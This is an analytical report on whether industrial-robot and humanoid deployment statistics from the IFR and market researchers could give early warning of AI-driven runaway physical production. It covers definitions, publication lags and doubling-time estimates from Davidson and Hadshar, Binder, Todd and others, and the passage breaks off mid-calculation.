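# Robot deployment statistics as an early warning of AI-driven physical automation

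## What robot statistics measure and what a leading indicator must do

Robot deployment statistics record how many robots companies build, ship and put to work. The best-known series come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that surveys robot makers every year. Market-research firms, customs offices and robot makers publish narrower figures, often sooner. People mostly use these numbers to follow the robot market, but if AI began to expand physical production quickly, the numbers might also show it in time to act.

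Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term "industrial explosion" for the extreme case of AI-driven physical automation, runaway growth in physical production once AI-directed machines can build more such machines. This would probably require many machines to grip, carry and assemble things, and someone would have to make and install them, so robot statistics might show it beginning. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) put the working stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. Whether anyone would notice a sharp acceleration in that growth depends on what the statistics count and how soon they are published. The IFR's head of statistics, Müller (2025), writes in *World Robotics 2025* that the survey's primary goal is to inform the robotics industry about itself, and the IFR did not design it as an early warning.

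### What counts as a robot

The IFR starts from the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes, which is fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform and used for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is a set of segments that turn or slide against one another, which amounts to an arm without the tool at its end. An axis is a direction in which the arm can turn or slide. Müller explains that a robot is reprogrammable if its user can change its movements without altering the machinery, and multipurpose if the user can adapt it to a different application by altering it physically. The standard example is the arm that welds car bodies on an assembly line. Its user can reprogram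 it for a new car model, or fit a different tool so that it can stack boxes.

This definition leaves out a good deal of automation. The IFR generally excludes dedicated equipment, meaning machinery designed for one special machine and controlled by it. Müller's examples include equipment that assembles circuit boards, loaders for machine tools and automated storage systems. A factory full of such equipment might run with almost no workers and barely add to the robot count.

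A professional service robot does commercial work outside industrial automation. The IFR requires a service robot to have at least two axes and to move within its environment. It separates professional machines run by trained operators, such as floor scrubbers in railway stations, from consumer machines, such as home vacuum cleaners. The IFR's rule of thumb is that a service robot "does not produce anything", but the boundary is not always clear in practice. A wheeled robot that carries parts around a car plant counts as a service robot, even though the plant needs those parts to build cars. If the same vehicle has an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so adding the two series together counts that machine twice.

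Humanoids are the newest and most loosely defined category. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". Some counts also include machines with a human-like torso on wheels. One common model is the G1, a two-legged robot about 1.3 metres tall from the Chinese company Unitree, which is strong in research and education, according to the market researcher Counterpoint Research.

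The G1's height affects whether it is included in humanoid sales figures. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, counting only robots taller than 140 centimetres and intended for uses other than research and entertainment. Fortune (2026), citing the research firm Omdia, reports that more than 13,000 humanoids were shipped that year. Both figures may well be right, but a reader who used the IFR's number for one year and Omdia's for the next would see the market nearly double when only the definition had changed.

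### From announcement to working stock

Every robot passes through a series of stages, and each statistic covers one of them. A company announces a production target, builds or converts a factory, and orders components such as motors and reducers (precision gearboxes that trade speed for torque at a robot's joints). It then produces the robots and ships them, and the buyer or a contractor installs them. If all goes well, the robots then do useful work, and they belong to the working stock until someone scraps them. In a growing industry these stages overlap, since a company may order parts while it is still building the factory, but each robot goes through them in this order.

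| Stage | Where a figure comes from | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced target | Company statements to investors and the press | Whether the company will build anything |
| Factory construction | Building permits; claims of nameplate capacity, the yearly output a factory could reach | How much the factory will make |
| Component orders | Order figures from makers of reducers, motors and sensors | Whether the parts go into robots or into storage |
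| Production | National statistics and robot associations, for example in Japan and Korea | Whether anyone buys the robots |
| Shipment | Market researchers, some robot associations, customs data | Where the robots end up and what they do there |
| Installation | The IFR's yearly survey | Whether the robots are busy |
| Useful work | No regular worldwide series | Nearly everything |
| Working stock | The IFR's estimate from past installations | How many of the older robots still run |

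Shipment data can misstate when and where robots are installed. Many robots go first to a system integrator, a firm that combines robots with conveyors and other equipment into a production cell. The integrator may hold a robot in inventory for months, or build it into a cell and export the cell. Other robots go through distributors, who often do not know what the final customer makes. The IFR would like makers to report the point of installation, but Müller says that it accepts shipment figures where nothing better exists. A robot that leaves the maker in November and starts welding in March can therefore be counted in the wrong year, and also in the wrong country if the integrator exported it. The country matters little for a world total, but the timing matters because shipment data do not distinguish robots piling up in integrators' warehouses from robots at work.

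Trade figures raise a different problem, because robot exports include more than factory robots. China's customs office reports the value of robot exports, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) gives a breakdown for the first quarter of 2026. Cleaning robots, a category customs added only that year, made up about two-thirds of the products that customs lists separately, so the total is a poor measure of factory automation.

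Useful work is the stage that matters most for the question of AI-driven production, but it has the least data. The closest available figures show who buys robots. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites an estimate by Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, that industrial and commercial applications took more than 70% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 50% a year before. That is a real shift in buyers, but the figures do not distinguish a robot on trial from one that has taken over a shift. The IFR notes that most current humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person to operate the machine remotely. Figures for the stock of ordinary industrial robots have the same gap, since an idle arm counts the same as one that runs day and night.

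### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify statistics by whether they move before, with or after the thing they are meant to track. In housing, building permits are a leading indicator of new homes. Developers take them out months before a house exists, so permits tend to rise and fall before completions do. Spending on building sites is a coincident indicator of a construction boom because it moves with the boom. The total number of homes in the country is a lagging indicator. Builders add only a small fraction to it even in a very good year, so by the time the total looks unusual, people in the trade have long known about the boom.

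The robot chain behaves in a similar way. Factory construction and component orders should rise before a surge in what robots produce, installations should rise shortly before the surge or along with it, and the working stock should respond last. Announced targets come earliest of all, but they require the least commitment. This is a general problem with leading indicators, because at earlier stages companies have committed less money and can back out more easily. A robot company can abandon a target even more easily than a developer can let a permit lapse.

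How early a stage comes is only half of the matter, because nobody can react to a figure before it is out. The publication lag is the time between an event and the release of the figure that records it. The lead time is the time between the published signal and the event it warns of. The two fit together simply:

lead time = (how far the stage runs ahead of the event) − (publication lag)

The IFR usually collects its industrial data between January and May, and it released the totals for 2025 on 24 September 2026. A robot that started work at the beginning of January 2025 therefore appeared in the published world total almost 21 months later, and one that started at the end of December appeared almost nine months later. In a hypothetical case where installations began to surge in January 2025 and output rose dramatically one year later, the surge would have come twelve months before the rise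 in output, but the published total would have come almost nine months after it.

Faster figures are available, but they are less reliable. Smart Analytics Global's estimate for the first half of 2026 was in the news by 10 August, about six weeks after the period ended. The firm puts Unitree at 5,900 humanoids for that half-year, according to WAM, while Counterpoint Research puts it at more than 7,000. Estimates this uncertain can still reveal a large change, but they would be a poor guide to a small one.

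A positive lead time is also useful only if it is longer than the time needed to respond. A company may be able to change an investment plan within a quarter, but a legislature will more likely need years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. The same signal may therefore help the company but come too late for the legislature.

An indicator can fail outright by giving a false alarm, which is a signal that the event does not follow, or by missing an event, which then comes without a signal. Suppose a ministry sounds the alarm whenever robot installations in any country grow by more than 30% in a year. Brazil would have set off a false alarm in 2025, when installations there rose by 38%. The IFR attributes the rise to the car industry, and most likely to investment by Chinese carmakers, which is ordinary industrial business and no sign that AI has started to multiply factories.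 Raising the threshold to 100% would exclude Brazil, but the ministry would then miss any real expansion that did not double a country's installations within a year. Whoever sets the threshold has to trade false alarms against misses, and the right balance depends on how much harm each would do.

No choice of threshold can prevent a missed warning caused by how the statistics define robots. If AI systems designed new factories around dedicated machinery that the IFR does not count, production could grow very fast while the count of industrial robots stayed close to its usual trend.

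### Doubling times

Growth rates for robots range from a few per cent a year to several hundred, and percentages that far apart are hard to compare by eye. Doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles at its current growth rate, puts them on one scale. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

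T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

The world's working stock of industrial robots grew 9% last year. At that rate, it would double in about eight years (ln 2 / ln 1.09 ≈ 8).

Smart Analytics Global estimates that about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 272% more than a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Here g is 2.72, so shipments grew to 3.72 times their earlier level. The natural logarithm of 3.72 is about 1.31, and dividing 0.693 by 1.31 gives a doubling time of 0.53 years, or a little over six months. Counterpoint Research puts growth over the same period at nearly 300%, which gives a doubling time of almost exactly six months, so the disagreement between the two firms hardly affects this result.

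The doubling times of eight years and six months are hard to compare because the first comes from 9% growth in a stock and the second from 272% growth in a flow of new shipments. A stock built up over many years nearly always grows more smoothly than the flow that feeds it. A fairer comparison for humanoid shipments is yearly installations of industrial robots, which rose by 11% in 2025 and would double in six to seven years at that rate. The gains also differ in size, since 9% of the industrial stock is roughly 400,000 machines, whereas the 272% gain in humanoids is about 14,000. A doubling time describes current growth and is not a forecast, because the formula assumes that the growth rate holds, and a young product with a small base seldom keeps the same rate for long.

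It is still useful for judging a publication lag, because a delay that matters little for a slow-growing quantity can leave the figure for a fast-growing one badly out of date. A yearly total describes, on average, the middle of its year, and the IFR's release in September 2026 comes almost fifteen months after the middle of 2025. In that time, a quantity growing by 9% a year gains about 11%, so the published figure is still roughly right, while one growing by 272% a year multiplies about fivefold.

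## How AI could expand physical production, and how fast

At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of industrial robots would double in about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, estimate that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about one year. A warning system would have to detect the shift from an eight-year doubling time to a one-year doubling time.

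In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking work before physical work, because physical tasks are more varied and data on them are expensive to collect. They also expect the acceleration in physical production to be slower once it starts. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies almost at once, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would still need years to make millions of robots.

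### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them as they work and use the data to reorganise whole factories. This requires better AI but no better robots, which is why Davidson and Hadshar put it first. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, and they get there by multiplying three factors:

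| Factor | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2× | People who lose office work to AI move into manual jobs |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. Multiplying the factors may count some of the gain twice, since a top firm probably owes part of its lead to good workers and good machines. The table also has no factor for equipment, materials or energy, and a warehouse crew cannot pack ten times as many boxes if no more boxes arrive. One commenter passed on the opposite objection, that if a few workers are many times better than the average, teaching everyone their methods could gain far more than a factor of two. The tenfold figure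 is best read as a guess at what the labour side alone might allow.

People can only work so efficiently, however well AI directs them, so in the second stage companies replace them with robots until factories run without human labour. Most importantly, the supply of physical labour then no longer depends on the number of people. A whole set of factories, rather than any single robot, could reproduce itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the robots might be humanoids at first, because engineers designed most equipment for people, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to take over as companies redesign the equipment.

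In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things on a very small scale. Smaller organisms generally reproduce faster than larger ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use this as a guide to how fast machines might eventually multiply. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. In the note, they call these figures an upper bound on speed, but Davidson conceded in the comments that this was wrong. He said engineers might do better than evolution, or might find that nothing as simple as a fruit fly can rebuild an economy. This stage is by far the most speculative and matters least for robot statistics, which do not count microscopic machines.

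### Two rough routes to a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. Both methods assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

The first route asks how long existing capital would take to produce its own value in new capital. A $1 billion factory that turned out $1 billion worth of machinery a year could in principle duplicate itself in a year. For US manufacturing as a whole, they take 2022 figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. Manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has billions, evidently a slip), so

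5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This division assumes the new machines sit idle until the whole stock has been copied. If each machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the same figures would give 2.1 × ln 2, or a little over 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They lengthen it because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because the division leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But autonomous factories could run day and night, which they think outweighs the labour cost. They also suggest that superhumanly good management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is roughly one year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the assumed improvement in management, which no factory has yet demonstrated.

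The second route asks how quickly a humanoid would pay for its own construction. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock would do three times as much, and if it matched the most productive people it would do twice as much again, which makes $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000 per robot,

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Davidson and Hadshar regard this estimate as too simple for two reasons. First, the $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory, because manufacturers normally spread the cost of a building over many years of output. If a manufacturer spreads it over ten years, but the robot population has to double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Second, building quickly is expensive, and a five-month doubling would mean putting up factories in weeks. They judge that both problems fade at a doubling time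 of about two years. They say that a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, while factory costs per robot would be only five times higher. The first ratio is nearer to five, but the conclusion still holds because the factory is only part of what a robot costs. They therefore move the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it on the assumption that human thinking work, which AI would replace, makes up half of today's construction cost. This again gives about one year or less.

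They put less weight on the second route than on the first, and describe the whole exercise as a "preliminary sketch of a rough order of magnitude estimate". The estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything the robots make. Davidson pointed out in the comments that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%, and that robots would double five times more slowly if this continued. A one-year doubling would then take five years, close to the note's figure of six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. The estimate therefore depends as much on how much owners reinvest as on what robots can do.

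Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. In most of the industries for which Davidson and Hadshar found data, production had to double between one and ten times to halve the cost. They expect one to five doublings for robots. If halving the cost took three doublings, and those took a year each, the next doubling would take about six months.

### The von Neumann growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a much more detailed version of the first calculation. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, was one of two people who suggested the capital-stock approach to Davidson and Hadshar, so the agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

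The calculation uses input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests all its output.

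Binder takes the BEA's tables for 2017, which divide the US economy into 398 sectors. They show, for example, how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. He adds BEA data on the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out, along with the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on. If nobody consumes anything, each sector's output has only three uses:

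x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed for every sector to grow at the rate g. The unknowns are g and the mix of sectors in x. This is an eigenvalue problem, and for tables of this kind it has one solution in which every sector's output is positive. That solution gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

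Suppose the model has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of machinery, and requires 80 cents of capital. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so the growth rate g is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 per year. Because growth compounds continuously in this model, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 1.4 years.

With the real tables, the answer depends on how hard the machines work. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity to set four levels of utilisation, and then adds costs and delays one at a time. His growth rates convert to these doubling times, in years:

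| Utilisation | Labour free | Plus robots and computing | Plus costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | Plus consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current operation | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency, around the clock with normal downtime | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.2 |

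Replacing workers with machines costs little. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body would cost $30,000. It would do work worth $30 an hour for 8,760 hours a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at current utilisation from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

Delays matter more, because a factory that takes two years to build in an economy that doubles every ten months ties up steel and concrete that could have more than doubled elsewhere. In the table, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The last column depends on a standard economic model of saving, and Binder offers it only as an illustration because competition between countries might push saving much higher.

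Energy could set a tighter limit. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect the energy needed to make another panel, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than that. Another commenter replied that this is true of current panels but is not a physical limit. Binder's model gives a similar result for current methods. Assuming emergency utilisation and no construction delays, an economy running entirely on solar power and batteries at projected 2030 costs would double in about 1.5 years, compared with 0.88 years for one running on fossil fuels.

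The result does not depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years. He left out Ireland and the United Kingdom because he considered their figures unreliable. Germany had the longest doubling time, at 1.8 years.

All of this applies to an economy that AI has already fully automated. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the calculation makes it hard to argue that machines physically cannot reproduce that fast, but does not show when, or whether, AI will be able to run them alone.

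### The slow first doubling

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth at this pace. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and metal production's share is 11 times. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output, so robot statistics alone would cover a small part of the boom.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change in mix would take, again assuming full automation from the start. Binder begins with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output would double in about five years if they invested 13% of GDP, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital. It would still double in about twelve years if they invested only 0.1%, because compounding soon matters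 more than the size of the initial investment.

In the full sector-by-sector model, machinery and metals double within months because so little capacity exists now. Electricity and other utilities, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would take 4.3 years to double at current utilisation and another 1.9 years for the second doubling. Around-the-clock operation would cut these to 2.4 and 1.4 years. Once he adds construction delays and realistic saving, the first doubling takes about four to five years across the most plausible cases. The number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within the first few years. On this model, a few heavy industries would grow extremely fast during the first several years of an industrial explosion, while total output would grow much more slowly.

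### How quickly could companies make the robots?

Binder's planner moves investment wherever it does the most good. Real manufacturers have to find suppliers and customers, and they have to bring down the price. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, makes a rough case that this could still go fast. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, at a production rate of perhaps 10,000 a year. In solar energy, costs fell by about 20% each time production doubled. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so

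$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

which he rounds to $10,000, about the cost of making a car. If such a robot ran continuously for three years, its hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add three cents. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects better algorithms to make this negligible within six years. He concludes that a robot able to do most physical jobs would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour, and that companies might want a billion a year.

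The price estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in price per doubling. Todd notes that estimates from other industries range from 5% to 40%. Over ten doublings, a 5% fall leaves the price near $60,000, while a 40% fall takes it to about $600. His figure of $10,000 is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence he cites allows for either extreme.

Todd bases his estimate of how fast robot production could grow on car factories, because American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted factories produced half as much by weight as before, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years. Going from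 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require production to grow tenfold every year.

Weight is a crude measure of manufacturing effort, because a humanoid has many precise joints in a small body. A reader replied under Todd's essay that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, since car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers. The reader thought robots were more like surgical machines and chip-making equipment, which manufacturers still build largely by hand, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Todd himself allows that a single part, such as a sensor, could limit production, a possibility that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since examined component by component. He calculates that if companies could not convert car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years with output doubling every year, or almost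 44 years at 30% annual growth, which he says many large companies have sustained. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-out two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, argues for a slower timetable in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He bases this on years of reporting on robotics. Six years before the discussion, he visited Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus, and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they are still far from everywhere, even though the company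 has grown a great deal. Lee suspects that maintenance, reliability and thin profit margins held them back.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that poor control software probably limits them more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however intelligent it was. Binder sides with Cotra because amputees have farmed and welded with simple hook prostheses that have no sense of touch, so he thinks a clever enough controller could do a lot with a crude hand. That is persuasive about dexterity, but Lee's concern about durability remains.

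The two timetables are closer than they seem. Suppose 10,000 adequate robots exist when Lee's 10-to-20-year period begins. Reaching 100 million would take about 13 doublings, and reaching a billion about 17. That means one doubling every 7 to 18 months, which would stand out in any shipment statistics. Todd's estimate of 17 years without converted factories also falls within Lee's range. The main disagreement is about when the period begins. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without people within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% even within twenty.

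### The economists' objection

Many economists expect much slower growth, whatever happens to robots, because the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They modeled the US economy as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and checked the model against past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs, so moving tasks from workers to machines raises growth. According to a Princeton (2026) summary, automation accounts for about half of past growth, but it can create bottlenecks and spread capital thinly over many tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

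The resulting forecasts are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes a projection from an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than the model allows. Jones and Tonetti mark their March 2026 draft as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

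Some physical tasks may be the hardest bottlenecks to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to an existing model of growth under advanced AI. If machines could not do one of those tasks at any cost, the economy would still need human labour even with unlimited computing power. If computing power were limited, a very high cost of automating the task could be enough to keep human labour necessary. But the model assumes, rather than shows, that such tasks exist.

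Binder argues that a small leftover share of human work wouldn't stop growth early, because workers can move to the tasks that remain. If 20 people in a workshop do one task each and machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 20 people can do the last one, and output can rise twentyfold before the workshop needs to hire anyone. By then, he argues, AI would probably have learned the last task too. This is a good argument, but it assumes that people can go where the work is and learn to do it. Lee points out that the remaining work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be at that mine, and an idle packer in Ohio is little help. Twentyfold is therefore an upper limit, and the real gain could be much smaller.

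Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti study GDP, which weights everything by its price, while Binder studies physical output. If machines made goods extremely cheap, goods would make up a shrinking share of GDP, and GDP growth could stay moderate while the tonnage of machinery doubled every year or two. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence against a physical expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also distinguishes GDP growth from physical growth, and notes that the latter is easier to measure.

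### Growth that robot counts would miss

In the first stage of physical growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe, output rises because AI directs people better and more people do manual work. Neither change requires companies to buy robots, so robot deployment statistics alone could miss this growth.

People who disagree about much else find something like this stage plausible. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse. Binder, whose model starts with full automation, still thinks more people might go to work in factories during the early boom, because making goods would suddenly pay better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes AI managing the human workers who build the first advanced robots.

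Suppose the first stage went as well as Davidson and Hadshar think it could, and output rose tenfold over five years, or about 58% a year. If the stock of industrial robots kept growing at its 2025 rate of 9%, it would be only 54% larger after five years. The number of robots per factory worker might even fall, because so many people would have moved into manual jobs. Companies would probably buy some extra robots, but growth a few percentage points above trend would look like an ordinary good year for robot makers. The change would be much more likely to show up in factory output per worker and industrial electricity use.

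## How the IFR counts installations and working robots

When companies move from directing workers better to replacing them with robots, their purchases should show up in the IFR's yearly report, *World Robotics*. Whether a surge would stand out depends on which robot makers report data, how the IFR estimates the number of working robots from yearly installations, and which machines it leaves out.

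### How one robot enters the data

When a Japanese company makes an arc-welding robot and sells it to a car-parts plant in Ohio, it reports the robot to the IFR on two forms early the following year. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), an academic review of the IFR's database, explains that one form sorts installations by country and application, and the other by country and customer industry. So the robot appears once as an arc-welding robot in the United States and once as a robot in the American car-parts industry.

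National robot associations send the IFR a second set of figures. The Japanese association reports what Japanese makers ship worldwide, and the North American one reports what companies in North America ship. If a Japanese maker sells a robot through an American subsidiary, both associations may report it, so the IFR removes duplicates. It also checks that each maker's two forms give the same total for each type of robot, and compares those totals with the associations' figures.

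The IFR requires its member robot makers to report and invites all others to do so. Müller says the associations' figures fill the gap when a maker does not report. He considers the data close to complete, and Jurkat and colleagues cite an estimate that the data cover more than 90% of the world market. A maker that reports to neither the IFR nor an association could still be missed. This risk is probably greatest in China, where many makers are new and legal restrictions allow the national association to report only on its members.

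The IFR hides any figure that comes from fewer than four companies, so that nobody can work out what one of them sold. In Müller's example, if only three companies sold robots for metal casting in a country, the IFR prints a zero for metal casting and moves the robots to a category for unspecified handling work. If that category also has fewer than four sellers, the IFR moves them to a category for unknown uses. For some small markets, it publishes only a combined figure, such as one for Australia and New Zealand.

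Jurkat and colleagues note that this rule affects data from 2014 onwards but does not apply to continents or the world. The world total is therefore unaffected, but the sum of the individual countries is too low. The rule could still obscure an early warning, because an AI-driven surge might well begin with one or two companies. If a single maker sold 20,000 arms for a job that no robot had done before, the world total would include them, but the breakdown by application would not show what they were used for.

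Many robots would have no recorded use even without the rule. Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average across countries and the years 1993 to 2019, 45% of the stock had no recorded industry and 28% had no recorded application. Small markets account for much of this, and the shares have fallen sharply since 2005.

The IFR also corrects figures for earlier years when new information arrives, but usually only slightly. *World Robotics Report* (2022) gave 517,385 installations for 2021. The regional figures for 2021 in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) add up to about 519,000, excluding robots of unknown region. Corrections of this size would not hide a surge in installations or create the appearance of one.

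### What the IFR found for 2025

The IFR's release for 2025 gives rounded main results of more than 600,000 installations and a stock of 5 million working robots. A Polish newspaper report on the release, Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*, gives the more exact figures of 603,000 and almost 5.1 million.

| Market | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
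|---|---|---|
| World | 603,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 24,800 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | about 7,800 | −11% |

China accounted for 59% of the world's robot installations. Installations rose by about 61,000 worldwide, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase. Outside China, installations grew by less than 1%. The United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market, but Europe installed 14% fewer robots than in 2024.

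According to the IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), installations of foreign robots in China grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese brands. This makes it less likely that the overall growth in China came only from better reporting by Chinese makers.

Because one country accounts for so much of the market, the world total is a poor way to detect a surge anywhere else. If US installations doubled from their 2025 level, the world total would rise by only about 6%, less than it grew in 2025.

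### The twelve-year rule

Nobody counts the robots that are actually at work. The Japanese association calculates a stock for Japan. For every other country, the IFR assumes that each robot works for twelve years and then leaves service at once, so it adds up the last twelve years of installations. If I(t) is the number of robots installed in year t and S(t) is the stock at the end of that year,

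S(t) = S(t − 1) + I(t) − I(t − 12)

At the end of 2024, the stock stood at 4,663,698. Companies installed another 603,000 robots in 2025, which would have made about 5.27 million if none had retired. The published stock was 9% higher than in 2024, or about 5.08 million. The difference implies that the IFR retired roughly 180,000 robots, nearly all of them from 2013:

4.66 + 0.60 − 0.18 ≈ 5.08 million

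The twelve-year figure is an educated guess. Müller cites a pilot study that the IFR and a United Nations commission carried out with major robot makers in 2000, which suggested that the true average might be closer to 15 years. German and American tax rules let owners write off a robot in five or six years. Müller thinks robots generally work longer than that, since owners can refurbish them, but he expects the cheap models that have recently become popular to last less than five years. The IFR plans to keep the twelve-year rule because it sees no practical way to observe the real stock.

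The assumed lifetime of a robot affects the size of the stock much more than its recent growth. If every robot lasted only five years, the stock at the end of 2025 would be just over 2.7 million, a little more than half the published figure. It would still have grown by 8% to 9% during the year.

### How the stock hides a surge

Installations in 2025 came to about 12% of the stock. At that ratio, 10% more installations would raise the growth of the stock by only 1.2 percentage points. Even a doubling would look fairly undramatic. Suppose companies installed 1,206,000 robots in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. The IFR would retire the robots from 2014, about 213,000 according to its regional figures, and the stock would grow by

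(1,206,000 − 213,000) / 5,080,000 ≈ 19.5%

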